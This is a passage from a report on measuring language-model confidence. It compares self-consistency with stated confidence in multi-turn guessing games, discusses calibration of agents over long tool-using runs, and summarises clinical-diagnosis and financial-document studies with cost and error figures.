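Much of the close fit between accuracy and stability also follows from how the two are calculated. If four of five answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too low, the average accuracy is 94% and the stability is about 86%. If the fifth is only 10% too low, they are 98% and about 95%. Occasional bad answers lower both numbers, so when a model is usually right, as these models were, most sets of answers will fall near a line.

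The check question also has a weakness, because it depends on a model declining to answer when it doesn't know. Gemini 3 Flash always guessed, so the check could never reject it. The procedure is easy to copy, but the chat services' memory feature needs to be off. The engineer first left it on, which made the repeated answers artificially consistent.

### Conversations in which clues arrive gradually

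In a conversation, the right level of confidence changes as the user supplies information. Zhang and colleagues, whose P(True) results appear earlier, also tested stated confidence and 20-sample self-consistency after each clue. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

On quiz questions, where the opening clue already describes only one answer, self-consistency was better calibrated than the simplest form of stated confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 11 to 37 percentage points for self-consistency and 39 to 59 for stated confidence. In the city-guessing game, the gaps were 38 to 69 and 49 to 75 points respectively, and self-consistency was slightly worse for both Qwen models. Early in that game, a model may name the same famous city every time, much as models kept to one reading of an underspecified question.

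Self-probing is harder here because the user also has to decide how much of the conversation to paste into the new session. Zhang and colleagues compared full conversations with short summaries of the same clues and found that the models' confidence changed while their accuracy hardly did. In the city game, the summary lowered the smaller Llama model's average stated confidence from 87% to 73% and raised the larger one's from 81% to 88%. A confidence cutoff chosen for full conversations may therefore be wrong for summaries.

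### When the answer depends on a long run of actions

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. A mistake can make the final answer wrong many steps later, and accurate confidence scores for each step aren't enough to work out how likely the whole run is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and correctly states 98% confidence in each. If its errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.98²⁰, about 67%. If all the errors fall in the same few runs, that chance could be as high as 98%.

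Lin and colleagues measured agents' stated confidence on four models in runs of up to 50 steps. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the scores from all stages also hid overconfidence late in the runs, so anyone monitoring an agent should check calibration separately for early and late steps.

An agent's run is harder to repeat than a question. If the agent has already sent an email or changed a file, a second run starts from a different situation, so a fair repeat needs a copy of the original one. Two successful runs may also take different steps, so only their results are worth comparing. Keeping the record of the run and repeating just the last step takes less computation, but every repeat then inherits the same earlier mistakes, and agreement will be too high. Hints are also hard to place, because a hint at the start may change what the agent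 looks for, while by the end the agent may already have found the evidence that settles the question.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the cost of repeating whole runs. They gave agents the records of 546 emergency admissions and let them choose which examinations and test results to see before making a diagnosis. One work-up with Claude Sonnet 5 took about 100 seconds and cost 15 cents. An agreement score needed five work-ups, which raised the cost to 73 cents per patient. That is trivial compared with the cost of an emergency admission, but repetition was this cheap only because the test results were already on file. With a live patient, the agent might request different scans in each work-up, and no hospital would perform them all just to compare the answers.

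Bao and colleagues' own agent avoided repeated work-ups by using a model that returns a probability for every option, which someone who sees only text can't do. The agent was right in 86.5% of cases overall. In the 49.3% where it was most confident (269 admissions), it was right 98.5% of the time, making about 4 errors, compared with about 70 in the other 277. Its score from one work-up separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as agreement among five work-ups by the text-writing agents.

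The text-only alternative that takes the least computation is to ask the agent for its confidence at the end. Sánchez (2026) did this in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, running six models three times on each of 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. When the folder included irrelevant documents, the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence had an average confidence of 93.5%, and 89% of them were right.

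A cutoff of 90% shows the practical difference between the two models on the full folder:

| Model | Answers with a stated confidence | Errors among them | Answers withheld | Errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 118 | 23 | 37 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 123 | 26 | 5 | 4 |

The cutoff reduces Fable 5's error rate from 19% to 11% but also withholds 23 right answers. It has almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, because nearly all of that model's answers are above the cutoff. Repeating the runs might separate GPT-5.6 Sol's answers better, but each pass through the questions with the full folder cost about $12, so five more would add about $60.

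The grading probably makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Sánchez's program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers on the full folder. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%.
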